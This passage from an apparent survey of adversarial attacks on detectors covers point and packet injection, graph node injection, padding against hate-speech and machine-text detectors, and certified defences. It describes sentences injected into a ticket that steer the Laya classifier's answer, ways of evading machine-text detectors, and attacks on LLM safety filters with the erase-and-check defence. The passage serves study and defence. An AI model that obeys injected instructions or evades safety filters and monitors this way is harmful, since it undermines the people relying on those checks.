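In the recorded data, adding a point enlarges the set and suppressing one shrinks it. A detector that looks at each point separately and keeps the maximum of each learned number, as MalSets does with strings, would never lose evidence of a car because of extra points. But this guarantee can fail in the scanner. If the scanner keeps only one return for each direction, a false point in front of the car replaces the real one behind it, so the light the attacker adds reaches the detector as an edit to the data.

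The car stays on the road in either case, so the first premise holds. The second premise is weaker than for spam because the attacker needs equipment that can time its pulses to match a moving scanner. The third depends on which error the attacker wants. Adding points is a natural way to make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Extra points can hide a real obstacle only by making it look like something else, and suppressing the obstacle's own points may be more direct.

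Network traffic has a similar problem with units. If malware contacts its server by sending ten packets of 120 bytes each, ten seconds apart, the attacker can insert dummy packets between them or pad each packet with extra bytes.

| What the detector looks for | Ten dummy packets of 500 bytes, one sent five seconds after each original | Padding every packet to 500 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| At least five packets of 120 bytes | Still flagged | Passes |
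| More than half of packets have 120 bytes | Passes | Passes |
| Repeated gaps of ten seconds | Passes | Still flagged |

Padding only adds bytes, but it edits existing packets, so the number of 120-byte packets falls from ten to zero. Dummy packets leave all ten originals unchanged but break up the gaps between them, just as extra function calls can break up a suspicious sequence in a program. Only the first rule is monotone under inserted packets, and only the third is monotone under padding, which changes the packets' sizes but not their timing.

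The payload survives if the receiver can separate it from the added content. Malware authors who run both the program and the server can arrange this, but a server the attacker doesn't control may reject the extra content. Padding and dummy packets also use bandwidth and may slow the connection, which matters little for a short daily message but much more for a large stolen database.

### New nodes and new links in graphs

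A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as accounts and friendships, or papers and citations. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add new nodes and link them to existing ones, or modify existing links and features.

If the network averages over neighbours, new links dilute the old ones. When fraudulent neighbours count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, an account with four neighbours, all fraudulent, has an average of 1.0. Adding links to four harmless accounts lowers the average to 0.5, even though all the fraudulent neighbours are still connected. The third premise therefore holds for the same reason as in the averaged spam filter.

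Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compared injection with modification. For a simplified network without a defence, they prove that an injection attack can do at least as much damage as the best modification attack with an equal or smaller budget. The proof translates one attack into the other:

1. Take a link that the modification attack adds between nodes u and v.
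2. Inject a new node w instead, and link it to both.
3. Choose w's features so that the network's answer for u is the same as with the direct link.
4. Adjust w's features further to do more damage.

Injection gets its advantage from the last step, because the attacker can design w, while a modification attacker who adds a link has to accept v as it is. Their comparison centres on modification attacks that add links, because earlier work had found these to be the most harmful. It therefore mostly compares two kinds of addition and doesn't show that adding in general beats deleting.

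The advantage disappears against a simple defence that drops every link between sufficiently dissimilar nodes. Linked nodes tend to resemble each other (homophily), but as the attack optimises w, it makes w less and less like its target. Chen and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that injection does no more damage against this defence than the modification attack it came from. In their experiments, injection had almost no effect against such a defence, while modification still changed some answers.

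They then made the injected nodes resemble their neighbours. The table shows the best accuracy any similarity-based defence achieved on four datasets, as a range over five injection methods. The last column is for a classifier that ignores links.

| Dataset | No attack | Ordinary injection | Injection of similar nodes | Classifier without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 85.7% | 83.1–83.6% | 42.2–57.0% | 61.8% |
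| Citeseer (citations) | 74.9% | 74.7–74.8% | 60.9–70.2% | 65.6% |
| Computers (products bought together) | 93.2% | 84.9–88.3% | 74.8–80.9% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv (citations) | 70.8% | 64.5–68.5% | 45.6–59.3% | 52.5% |

No injected node can fool the classifier in the last column, because it ignores neighbours. Ignoring them lowers accuracy by between 9 and 24 percentage points when there is no attack. On Cora, every method of injecting similar nodes made the best similarity-based defence less accurate than this classifier. A defender doesn't have to ignore neighbours, though, because other defences did better. The strongest combinations that Chen and colleagues tested kept at least 75% accuracy on Cora.

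Injected nodes don't always stand out, even when the attacker makes no effort to hide them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker could only connect a graph to real users taken from other graphs and couldn't change their features. Homophily barely changed and never fell below the range seen in training, so a filter that rejected only graphs below that range would have let every attacked test graph through.

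The first premise is less secure for graphs than it looks. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined artificial graphs in which the researchers knew how each node's true class depended on its links. For nodes with few links, adding one or two often changed the true class. A model that keeps its old answer is then wrong, like the certified digit classifiers that kept labeling an image as a 3 after it had become a 5. A real fraudster who adds a few links is still committing fraud, but when a model infers a paper's subject from its citations, the links are part of what the label means.

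How hard it is to change a graph depends on who controls its nodes. An attacker can open new accounts, but can't make other people's accounts link to each other. Chen and colleagues attribute the growing interest in node injection to the fact that changing an existing graph is often impractical.

### What carries over from spam and malware

Dilution applies to the widest range of input types. If a detector averages over words, packets or neighbours, or scales a picture or recording to a fixed size, an attacker can lower the score without finding content that the detector scores as benign. A defender can look for this weakness by checking whether the feature mapping divides by a total or discards detail as the input grows.

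The guarantee for monotone detectors carries over only where the original elements reach the detector intact. That is plausible for sets of packets, and for laser points if the scanner keeps several returns. The guarantee fails for patches because the detector can't use evidence that a patch covers. Bayer and colleagues also warn that if too many people in the training pictures carry patches, the detector may come to treat a patch as a sign of a person and raise more false alarms.

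In graphs, too, defenders can filter out additions that stand out, so attackers can add nodes that resemble their neighbours, just as spammers add padding that resembles ordinary mail.

The high evasion rates don't carry over to physical attacks. A word added to an email reaches the filter exactly as the spammer typed it, but a printed pattern must still work despite changes introduced by the printer, weather, distance and camera. In the largest commercial test, 28 of 30 attempts failed in the step from simulation to road test. Random additions also have different effects. Random dictionary words made spam easier for the Hotmail filters to detect, whereas a blank grey square hides part of a person. Patch experiments therefore need a control with a plain patch of the same size, to separate the effect of the attacker's pattern from the effect of covering part of the person.

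## Additions against neural text classifiers

The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked gave each word one weight, so "meeting" lowered the spam score even in a list of unrelated words below an advertisement. Neural text classifiers process words in context and could learn that such a list is unrelated to the advertisement. Experiments since 2017 show that added text can still change their classifications, although harmless padding isn't always the most effective addition.

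### What context changes

Many current text classifiers are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each token using information from the other tokens. Attention determines how much each token contributes. If token i has relevance aᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Suppose an insult has a relevance of 3 and every word in an unrelated passage has a relevance of 0. With 10 unrelated words, the insult gets 67% of the weight, and with 100 it gets 17%. If training had raised the insult's relevance to 8, it would keep 97% of the weight even with 100 unrelated words. A network that uses context can therefore make dilution almost harmless, but it learns to ignore unrelated text only if its training examples reward that.

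The classifier then combines these lists of numbers into one score, a step called pooling. Averaging the lists dilutes the payload, as in the averaged spam filter. Taking the maximum doesn't provide the same guarantee as in the Android detector MalSets, because an added word can change a transformer's numbers for the insult itself.

Many of these models also process only a fixed number of tokens, so a long passage in front of the payload can push it past that limit, as in the toy filter that scored only three words.

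### A distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ran an early test of added text on systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph and changed nothing else. One system correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

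The table shows averages for the four systems they studied most closely. The F1 score here measures how many words a system's answer shares with the correct one.

| Added text | Access to the system | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7% |
| Ten common words, chosen by search | Many queries, with answer probabilities | 46.1% |
| One random sentence that resembles the question | None | 43.4% |
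| The most damaging of up to five such sentences | A few queries | 31.3% |
| Ten common words or words from the question, chosen by search | Many queries, with answer probabilities | 6.7% |

Across all 16 systems that Jia and Liang tested, adding the most damaging sentence lowered the average score from 75.4% to 36.4%. These systems date from 2017 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

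The attack doesn't quite fit the argument for additions, because a question-answering system has no malice score that harmless content could lower. The added sentence works by giving the system something to choose over the real answer. Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability: the system treats a sentence that shares words with the question as if it answered the question.

### Friendly words and hate speech

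Hate-speech detectors are closer to spam filters. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven of them and appended 10 to 50 random words to each hateful text. They took the words from either a list of common English words or the non-hateful part of the detector's training data. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. These scores also depend on false alarms, so they can't be converted directly into evasion rates.

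| Detector and training data | No attack | Common English words | Non-hateful words | Non-hateful words, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Simple neural network on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
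| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| LSTM, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process words in order. They were still vulnerable to added text, and two of the CNN+GRU detectors almost stopped working. However, the tweets averaged about 20 words, so the added text was often longer than the tweet. The researchers don't report how the detectors did with only two or three added words.

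The three-class detector's results barely changed because it sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that most of its training tweets were offensive rather than hateful, and friendly words are not evidence for the offensive class. Whether harmless content lowers a score can therefore depend on which other classes the detector learned to distinguish from the malicious one.

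Retraining on padded examples restored most of the performance the other detectors had lost, much as it had for the Hotmail spam filters. The attacker in this test kept drawing words from the same source.

Appending words was the most damaging of the changes tested on the two character-based detectors. The word-based detectors were more vulnerable to the removal of all spaces, which turned a whole tweet into one unknown word. The paper's title refers to an attack that removes the spaces and then adds the word "love". On Google Perspective, which rates the toxicity of comments, this attack lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37. Because the attack also deletes characters, these results don't show the effect of additions alone.

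Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way classifiers assign a text to the class it resembles more as a whole, even though any hateful content makes a text hateful. They suggest detectors that look only for hateful features, which would make them monotone. This approach risks false alarms. In their tests of Perspective, inserting a swear word into "I love you" raised its toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77, and a detector that flagged every text containing that word would also block such messages.

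### Detectors of machine-written text

Some detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 of them, eight open-source and four commercial, on more than 6 million texts, including versions with 11 kinds of change. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts. They oppose using such detectors to discipline people.

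The table shows the share of machine-written text that detectors flagged. The averages are calculated from the published results and leave out ZeroGPT, because the researchers could not get its false positive rate to 5%. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two language models, and Originality is a commercial product.

| Kind of change | What changed | Average of 11 detectors | Binoculars | Originality |
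|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.1% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Insertion | Paragraph breaks | 58.6% | 71.7% | 85.1% |
| Insertion | Extra spaces | 48.6% | 70.1% | 84.9% |
| Insertion | Invisible characters | 63.7% | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| Deletion | Half of all articles ("a", "an", "the") | 54.0% | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| Substitution | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 31.3% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Substitution | Synonyms | 55.9% | 43.5% | 96.5% |
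| Paraphrase | The whole text | 63.6% | 80.3% | 96.7% |

Substituting look-alike letters reduced detection the most on average, halving the share of text caught. Paraphrasing hardly changed the average, and the detector Originality caught more text after it. However, the attacks changed different amounts of text. Dugan and colleagues replaced every letter that had a look-alike but added extra spaces at only 20% of the gaps between words, because they wanted each change to stay inconspicuous. The comparison therefore ranks the attacks only at the levels tested, and applying another change more heavily might reduce detection more.

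Dugan and colleagues observe that invisible characters seem to make a detector flag either nearly everything or nearly nothing, a split that the average result does not show. The attacker only adds characters, but they break up the words, so the detector receives different tokens.

None of RAID's insertions adds words, so the benchmark doesn't test whether adding a few human-written paragraphs would hide machine-written text. They might hide it by diluting its effect on the detector's score. Suppose a detector scores each word by how improbable it is under a language model, averages the scores, and flags any text with an average below 3. If machine-written words average 2 and human-written words average 4, adding an equal length of human writing raises the average to 3, and the text passes.

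One possible defence is to discard the passages that look most human before scoring the rest. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that this made a detector more robust to paraphrasing. It might also remove padding, but the reported attacks rewrote existing text and didn't add new text.

### Rewriting against newer detectors

Detectors have improved on unmodified text since RAID. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* that several teams' detectors caught over 99% of RAID's machine-written text at a 5% false positive rate, after training on text about the same subjects and from the same language models. Most recent attacks on such detectors edit the text, and their success depends heavily on the kind of edit.

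Look-alike letters still fool detectors when nobody cleans the input. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Creo and Pudasaini in which such letters reduced the average score of seven detectors from 0.64 to −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), the attack evaded one detector in 41% of cases, but in only 2% after the researchers converted the letters back. Converting them takes little effort, so a defender has little reason not to do it.

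Synonym substitution is harder to reverse. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that, after synonym substitution, Binoculars missed 70.3% of RAID's machine-written text at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper's own detector missed 31.6% with almost no false positives. Inserting spaces or paragraph breaks had little effect on it.

Results for paraphrasing conflict. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by a small language model never made text harder to detect and often made it easier. The paper attributes this to patterns that the rewriting model adds. Heavier rewriting, aimed at removing typical signs of machine writing, reduced one detector's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

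Tools built for evasion do better still. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of texts labelled as AI-written after one such tool had rewritten them. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had a language model rewrite 991 machine-written answers in the style of named authors, and the median score on one commercial detector fell from 100% to 0%. The rewrites were much longer than the originals, so added text may have contributed to the drop. The researchers didn't measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

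In some of these newer detectors, evidence of human writing can still cancel evidence of machine writing. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a score that adds up both kinds of evidence, so an attacker could in principle lower it with additions alone. However, the paper's instructions to its simulated attacker describe completely removing the machine-like features as the most reliable method.

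### Where the attacker may write

A rule that the attacker "may add text" is incomplete if the classifier reads several pieces of text written by different people. Laya, an open transformer model, takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers with descriptions, and returns a probability for each answer. If a company used it to sort support tickets, the customer would write the ticket and the company would write the answers and their descriptions.

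In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) tested each of these places separately on 566 examples. The table compares the released model with a version they trained further on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained sentences written to dictate the answer. The percentages cover only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| What the attacker may do | What counts as success | Released model | Further-trained model |
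|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence to the text telling the model what to answer | The attacker's answer wins | 59.3% | 36.3% |
| Add a sentence to one answer's description | The attacker's answer wins | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Add another possible answer (three versions) | The added answer wins | 14.7–18.7% | 4.7–11.8% |
| Insert or replace characters in the text | Any wrong answer | 36.2% | 34.9% |

Laya would have looked almost immune to additions in a test that let the attacker add sentences only to the descriptions. A customer who can write only the ticket has more useful access than an attacker who can add only to the descriptions.

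The position of the added text within the ticket also matters. Against the released model, a single sentence naming the attacker's answer succeeded 51% of the time at the end of the ticket and 35% at the start. Against the further-trained model, the rates were 30% and 12%. But insertions against the BERT and GPT-2 spam filters worked better near the beginning, so a defender can't assume that the same position is the worst case for every model.

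Unlike shorter additions, longer additions to Laya worked better before the text than after it. A 300-word passage that named the attacker's answer and quoted its description succeeded 50% of the time when placed before the text and 14% when placed after it. Khan and Akhil P suggest that the model may treat the opening passage as the main content, or that the passage may push part of the real text out of the 512 tokens the model can read. They didn't test either explanation.

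Laya seems to give less weight to some irrelevant text. Adding 100 words of neutral office prose after the text made 17% of its correct answers wrong, and adding 300 words made 16% wrong. If simple averaging had caused the errors, the longer passage should have done more harm. A sentence naming the attacker's answer also worked less well when repeated eight times than when used once. Padding still causes errors, but text that points to a particular answer is much more effective.

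Inserting an invisible character after every visible one did more damage than any added sentence, and the further-trained model lost 72% of its correct answers. Across 16 kinds of character change, the damage was closely correlated with the number of extra tokens. In a threat model that measures attacks by the number of added words, the invisible-character attack would score zero.

Average success rates also understate what a persistent attacker can do. After training on several kinds of attack, Laya followed added strings only 5% of the time on average. But an attacker who could see its probabilities and choose the best of 34 strings for each example succeeded 58% of the time. All the examples were synthetic, a language model supplied the labels, and the researchers wrote the attacks by hand, so the rates may differ on real tickets.

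Attackers can also use additions to cause false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, studied websites that use one model to classify posts and another to detect tampering. The attack inserts words until the second model raises an alarm while the first still classifies the post correctly, with the aim of making human moderators stop trusting the alarms. It lowered the tampering detectors' average accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset. Rusert counts the alarms as errors, although the attacker had altered the posts. A monotone detector does not prevent this attack, because additions can still raise its score.

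### When the added text changes the meaning of the whole

To keep the correct answer unchanged, Jia and Liang required that an added sentence not contradict it, and they tested people on the altered paragraphs. One random added sentence lowered the human F1 score from 92.6% to 89.2%, a much smaller drop than for the computer systems. With the most damaging of up to five sentences, the human score was 79.5%, but this score takes the worst of several attempts, so it also counts people's ordinary mistakes.

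Gröndahl and colleagues ran no such test. They assume that readers can tell where the hateful text ends and the unrelated words begin, and argue that harmless additions should not turn hate speech into ordinary speech. That is reasonable for random words, but other additions can change what a post means. If someone writes "My neighbour shouted this at me today" above an insult, the insult is intact, but the post is now a complaint about it. A detector that ignores the first sentence has to classify the victim's post the same way as the neighbour's insult.

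A threat model for hate speech detection should allow an addition only if a person who reads the whole post would still take the post as an attack on its target. Checking this requires human readers or a list of additions that researchers have already tested on people.

When someone adds to machine-written text, the detector's correct answer may depend on the rule it is meant to enforce. Suppose a student adds three paragraphs of their own to one machine-written paragraph, and the detector passes the essay. The student has evaded the rule if it bans any machine-written passage, but the detector is correct if the rule only requires students to write most of the essay themselves.

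## Whether robustness to one set of changes covers another

A spam filter that withstands added words may fail when the spammer deletes one, and a filter that withstands each change alone may fail when the spammer makes both. Defenders can prove that a detector resists a stated set of changes, or they can train it on examples of attacks. Logic alone determines much of what such a proof covers. Experiments are needed to find out how well training protects against other attacks, and their results differ between domains.

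### Subsets and combinations

A detector that is robust to a set of changes is also robust to any subset of them. For example, a filter that withstands up to ten added words also withstands up to five. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the set, even one as small as deleting a single letter from the message.

Suppose a filter flags messages that score 1.0 or more, and a spam message scores 1.5.

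| Change to the message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Flagged |
| Best allowed addition | 1.1 | Flagged |
| Best allowed deletion | 1.1 | Flagged |
| Both | 0.7 | Passes |

The filter is robust to the additions and to the deletions, but a message with both changes belongs to neither set. Each change lowers the score by 0.4, which is less than the gap of 0.5, but together they lower it by 0.8. Testing each change separately would miss this attack.

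The result also depends on whether the two changes share a budget. If the spammer has to split one budget evenly between them, and half the budget has half the effect, each change lowers the score by 0.2, leaving it at 1.1. A threat model that allows both additions and deletions should therefore state whether they share a limit.

Monotone detectors, whose scores never fall when content is added, are an exception. Any mix of additions and deletions amounts to deleting some of the original and then adding to what remains. The additions can't lower a monotone detector's score, so one that withstands the deletions alone also withstands them combined with any additions.

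### Guarantees that count bytes

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors against changes measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte additions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into another. It uses a form of randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. RS-Del alters each copy by deleting each byte with probability p.

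The guarantee for additions follows in three steps:

1. Let μ be the share of copies that the detector flags before the attack.
2. If the attacker adds r bytes, random deletion removes all of them from a copy with probability pʳ. What is left of that copy comes only from the original file.
3. The detector therefore flags at least μpʳ of the copies after the attack, and the file stays flagged if μpʳ is at least ½.

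Other changes have their own formulas. The table applies them to a file with μ = 0.99 and p = 0.995.

| What the attacker may do | Condition for the guarantee | Largest r |
|---|---|---|
| Add bytes | μpʳ ≥ ½ | 136 |
| Delete bytes | 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ ≥ ½ | 780 |
| Add, delete and replace bytes in any mixture | μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½ | 134 |

The same detector has three different guarantees for the same file, and only the last covers combinations of changes. The published formulas are easy to misread because Huang and colleagues count the changes that turn the altered file back into the original, so their formula for deletions covers bytes that the attacker added. In practice, RS-Del estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

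On one collection of Windows programs, setting p to 99.5% lowered accuracy on unmodified files from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median guarantee covered 137 changed bytes, about 0.06% of the file. Raising p to 99.9% increased the median guarantee to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. On another collection, a median guarantee of only 68 bytes lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

Gimenez and colleagues object that limits on the size of a change are unrealistic for malware, because an attacker only has to keep the program working. In defence of small limits, Huang and colleagues tested a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with a change small enough for some of Huang and colleagues' certificates to cover. But this doesn't show that attackers will keep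 their changes small when they face a neural network. Appending 10,000 bytes takes little effort and falls far outside the guarantee.

### Guarantees that count blocks

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, certify against much larger changes by limiting where they occur. Their detector cuts a file into chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. A block of b bytes can affect at most

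Δ = ⌈b/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If n_m chunks look malicious and n_b look benign, the guarantee requires

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ for an inserted block, and n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ for a block that overwrites existing bytes.

Overwriting needs twice the margin because it can turn a malicious vote into a benign one, whereas insertion only adds benign votes. If a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes and 80 of them look malicious, the margin is 60. The formulas then guarantee detection after the attacker inserts up to 30,208 bytes or overwrites up to 14,848.

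When the new block starts partway through an original chunk, it alters that chunk, and the insertion formula doesn't count the vote this can change. In the example, 59 new chunks plus one altered chunk could produce 79 malicious votes and 80 benign ones. To keep the original chunks aligned, the method pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. This works for blocks inserted between sections, but bytes inserted inside a section can still shift everything after them in that section.

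With MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, chunk voting lowered accuracy on unmodified files only slightly, from 97.0% to 96.1%. The table shows the share of files the detector classified correctly with a guarantee.

| Size of the block, as a share of the file | Inserted | Overwriting existing bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 80.5% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.1% | – |
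| 100% | 0% | – |

An attacker who doubles the file's size can always outvote the original chunks. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection fell sharply once inserted benign content was as large as the file. The certificate therefore increases the amount of content an addition-only attack needs, but it does not rule the attack out when files are as easy to pad as malware is.

Guarantees stated in blocks overlap only partly with guarantees stated in bytes. Sixteen single-byte replacements scattered through the example file exceed the limit for chunk voting, because the formula counts two chunks for each replacement. RS-Del's guarantee for 134 changes would easily cover those replacements, but it would not cover a single inserted block of 30,000 bytes.

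Gibert and colleagues also tested both methods against an attack that inserted content in several places. With MalConv as the underlying network, chunk voting still caught 85.2% of the malware and RS-Del 66.0%. This comparison may be unfair to RS-Del, because Gibert and colleagues report deleting 3% of the bytes in each copy, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the formula for mixed changes gives no guarantee against even one changed byte.

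Later work has moved smoothing from bytes to features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) groups a detector's features, blanks out some and adds noise to others. A limit on feature changes is hard to translate into a limit on what the attacker can do, since one inserted block can change many features.

### Guarantees for added text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, apply deletion to filters that detect harmful requests to chatbots. Their method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method erases, one of the erased versions is the original request, so the method flags the prompt if the filter recognises that request.

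The guarantee depends on which tokens the method tries erasing. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three sets of allowed changes, each containing the one before it in the table. The numbers of versions are for a 20-token prompt with at most six erased tokens. The other columns give results for a filter based on DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check | Largest limit tested | Safe prompts passed at that limit |
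|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 30 tokens | Above 98% |
| In one block anywhere | 105 | 30 tokens | 98.3% |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,459 | 6 tokens | 99.2% |

A guarantee against six scattered tokens also covers a six-token suffix, but a guarantee against a 30-token suffix doesn't cover a single token added in the middle of the prompt. The main drawback of the wider guarantee is that it takes longer to check. Checking a safe prompt took 28 seconds for six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for one block of up to 30 tokens.

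The DistilBERT filter recognised all 120 harmful test prompts, so the certified detection rate was 100%. Without erase-and-check, an attack that added 20 tokens got all of them past the same filter. A filter using the larger model Llama 2 recognised 92% of harmful prompts, so its certified rate was also 92%.

Each extra check gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable, such as one triggered by the bank's warning that differs from a scam only by the word "Never". Erase-and-check also gives no guarantee against rewording, because erasing tokens can't restore a word that the attacker has replaced.

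### PDF detectors verified against insertions and deletions

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trains neural networks to resist particular sets of insertions and deletions, then attacks them with changes outside those sets. The objects in a PDF form a tree, with separate branches under the root for things like pages and metadata. Each network's input features record which paths exist in the tree. The paper measures changes by the number of branches affected, so inserting a thousand pages counts as one change if they all go into the pages branch.

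During training, they calculated bounds on the network's output over all the feature lists that a given property allowed, and adjusted the network to improve the worst case. They later used the same kind of calculation to verify the finished networks. The allowed feature lists include some from PDFs that no longer work, so the guarantees are stricter than they need to be.

The table shows the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which the analysis guaranteed detection.

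| Detector | False positives | Delete in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert in one branch | Insert in any branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on deletion in one branch | 0.33% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on insertion in one branch | 0.59% | 46.4% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Trained on both | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
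| Trained on both, and on insertion in any branches | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Training on deletions in one branch carried over well to deletions in two branches. Training on insertions in one branch gave no guarantee against insertions in several branches, and it halved the guaranteed detection rate under deletion. A network that learns not to treat harmless structure as evidence that a file is safe may rely more on a few malicious paths, which an attacker can then delete.

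One published result conflicts with the subset rule. For a network trained only on insertion in any branches, the analysis guaranteed detection of 99.2% of files under that change but only 91.9% under insertion in one branch. Insertion in one branch is a special case of insertion in any branches, so the true figure for one branch must be at least 99.2%. The lower figure must come from imprecise bounds or an error.

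None of these figures covers an attacker who inserts in one branch and deletes in another. Chen and colleagues tested such mixtures with a search that mutated real PDFs and ran them to check that they were still malicious. The search eventually got every test file past the network trained on both changes, but the verified properties made evasion harder, since it took as many as 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

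The monotone trees were easier to evade than the network trained on all three properties. An attack that deleted objects and moved the malicious code elsewhere in the file got every PDF past the trees with at most 10 feature changes. The network still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of a similar attack.

Chen and colleagues also copied suspicious objects out of malicious PDFs and put them into a harmless one. The resulting files don't contain the whole original malicious file, so they fall outside every insertion property. The network trained on one-branch insertions and deletions detected none of them. The network trained on all three properties detected 50.8%, and the monotone trees detected 48.8%.

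### Training against several kinds of change

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain why robustness to one change can conflict with robustness to another. They describe an artificial task with one strong feature, which usually indicates the right class, and many weak ones, which are informative only when added together. A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every feature, but fails if the attacker uses the whole budget on the strong feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable budgets, no classifier for this task can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

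The conflict was milder on real image data. Training on several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each kind alone. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ norm limits kept only about 50% accuracy, partly because it had learned to block the attacks used in training, which follow the slope of the model's error, but not other attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so stronger tests might lower their figures further.

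Combining two detectors helps a defender more in malware detection than in ordinary image classification. Tramèr and Boneh warn that two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither when combined. But a malware defender can block every file that either detector flags. If one detector still flags a malicious file after additions and the other still flags it after deletions, the combined system withstands either change alone. It also has the false positives of both detectors, and it can still fail when the attacker combines the changes.

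Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who divide a budget between two kinds of change. For linear classifiers, mixing two norm-limited changes is no more effective than using the better one alone, as in the toy filter with a shared budget. But dividing the budget between pixel noise and a small rotation or shift can do more damage than using it all on either one, even to a linear classifier.

### From altered features to real attacks

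Generating real attacks for training is slow, so many defenders train on altered feature lists that may not match any real input. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tong and colleagues as evidence that robustness gained this way can extend to real attacks.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on unrealistic attacks that take little compute and tested them against realistic ones. They found that whether this training protects against realistic attacks depends on the domain.

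| Domain | Realistic attack used in the test | Time per realistic example, relative to a cheap one | Did cheap examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Changes traffic features within realistic limits | 8 times | Yes, effectively |
| Text | Replaces words with synonyms | 5 times | Somewhat |
| Windows malware | Modifies real programs | 22,650 times | Little or not at all |

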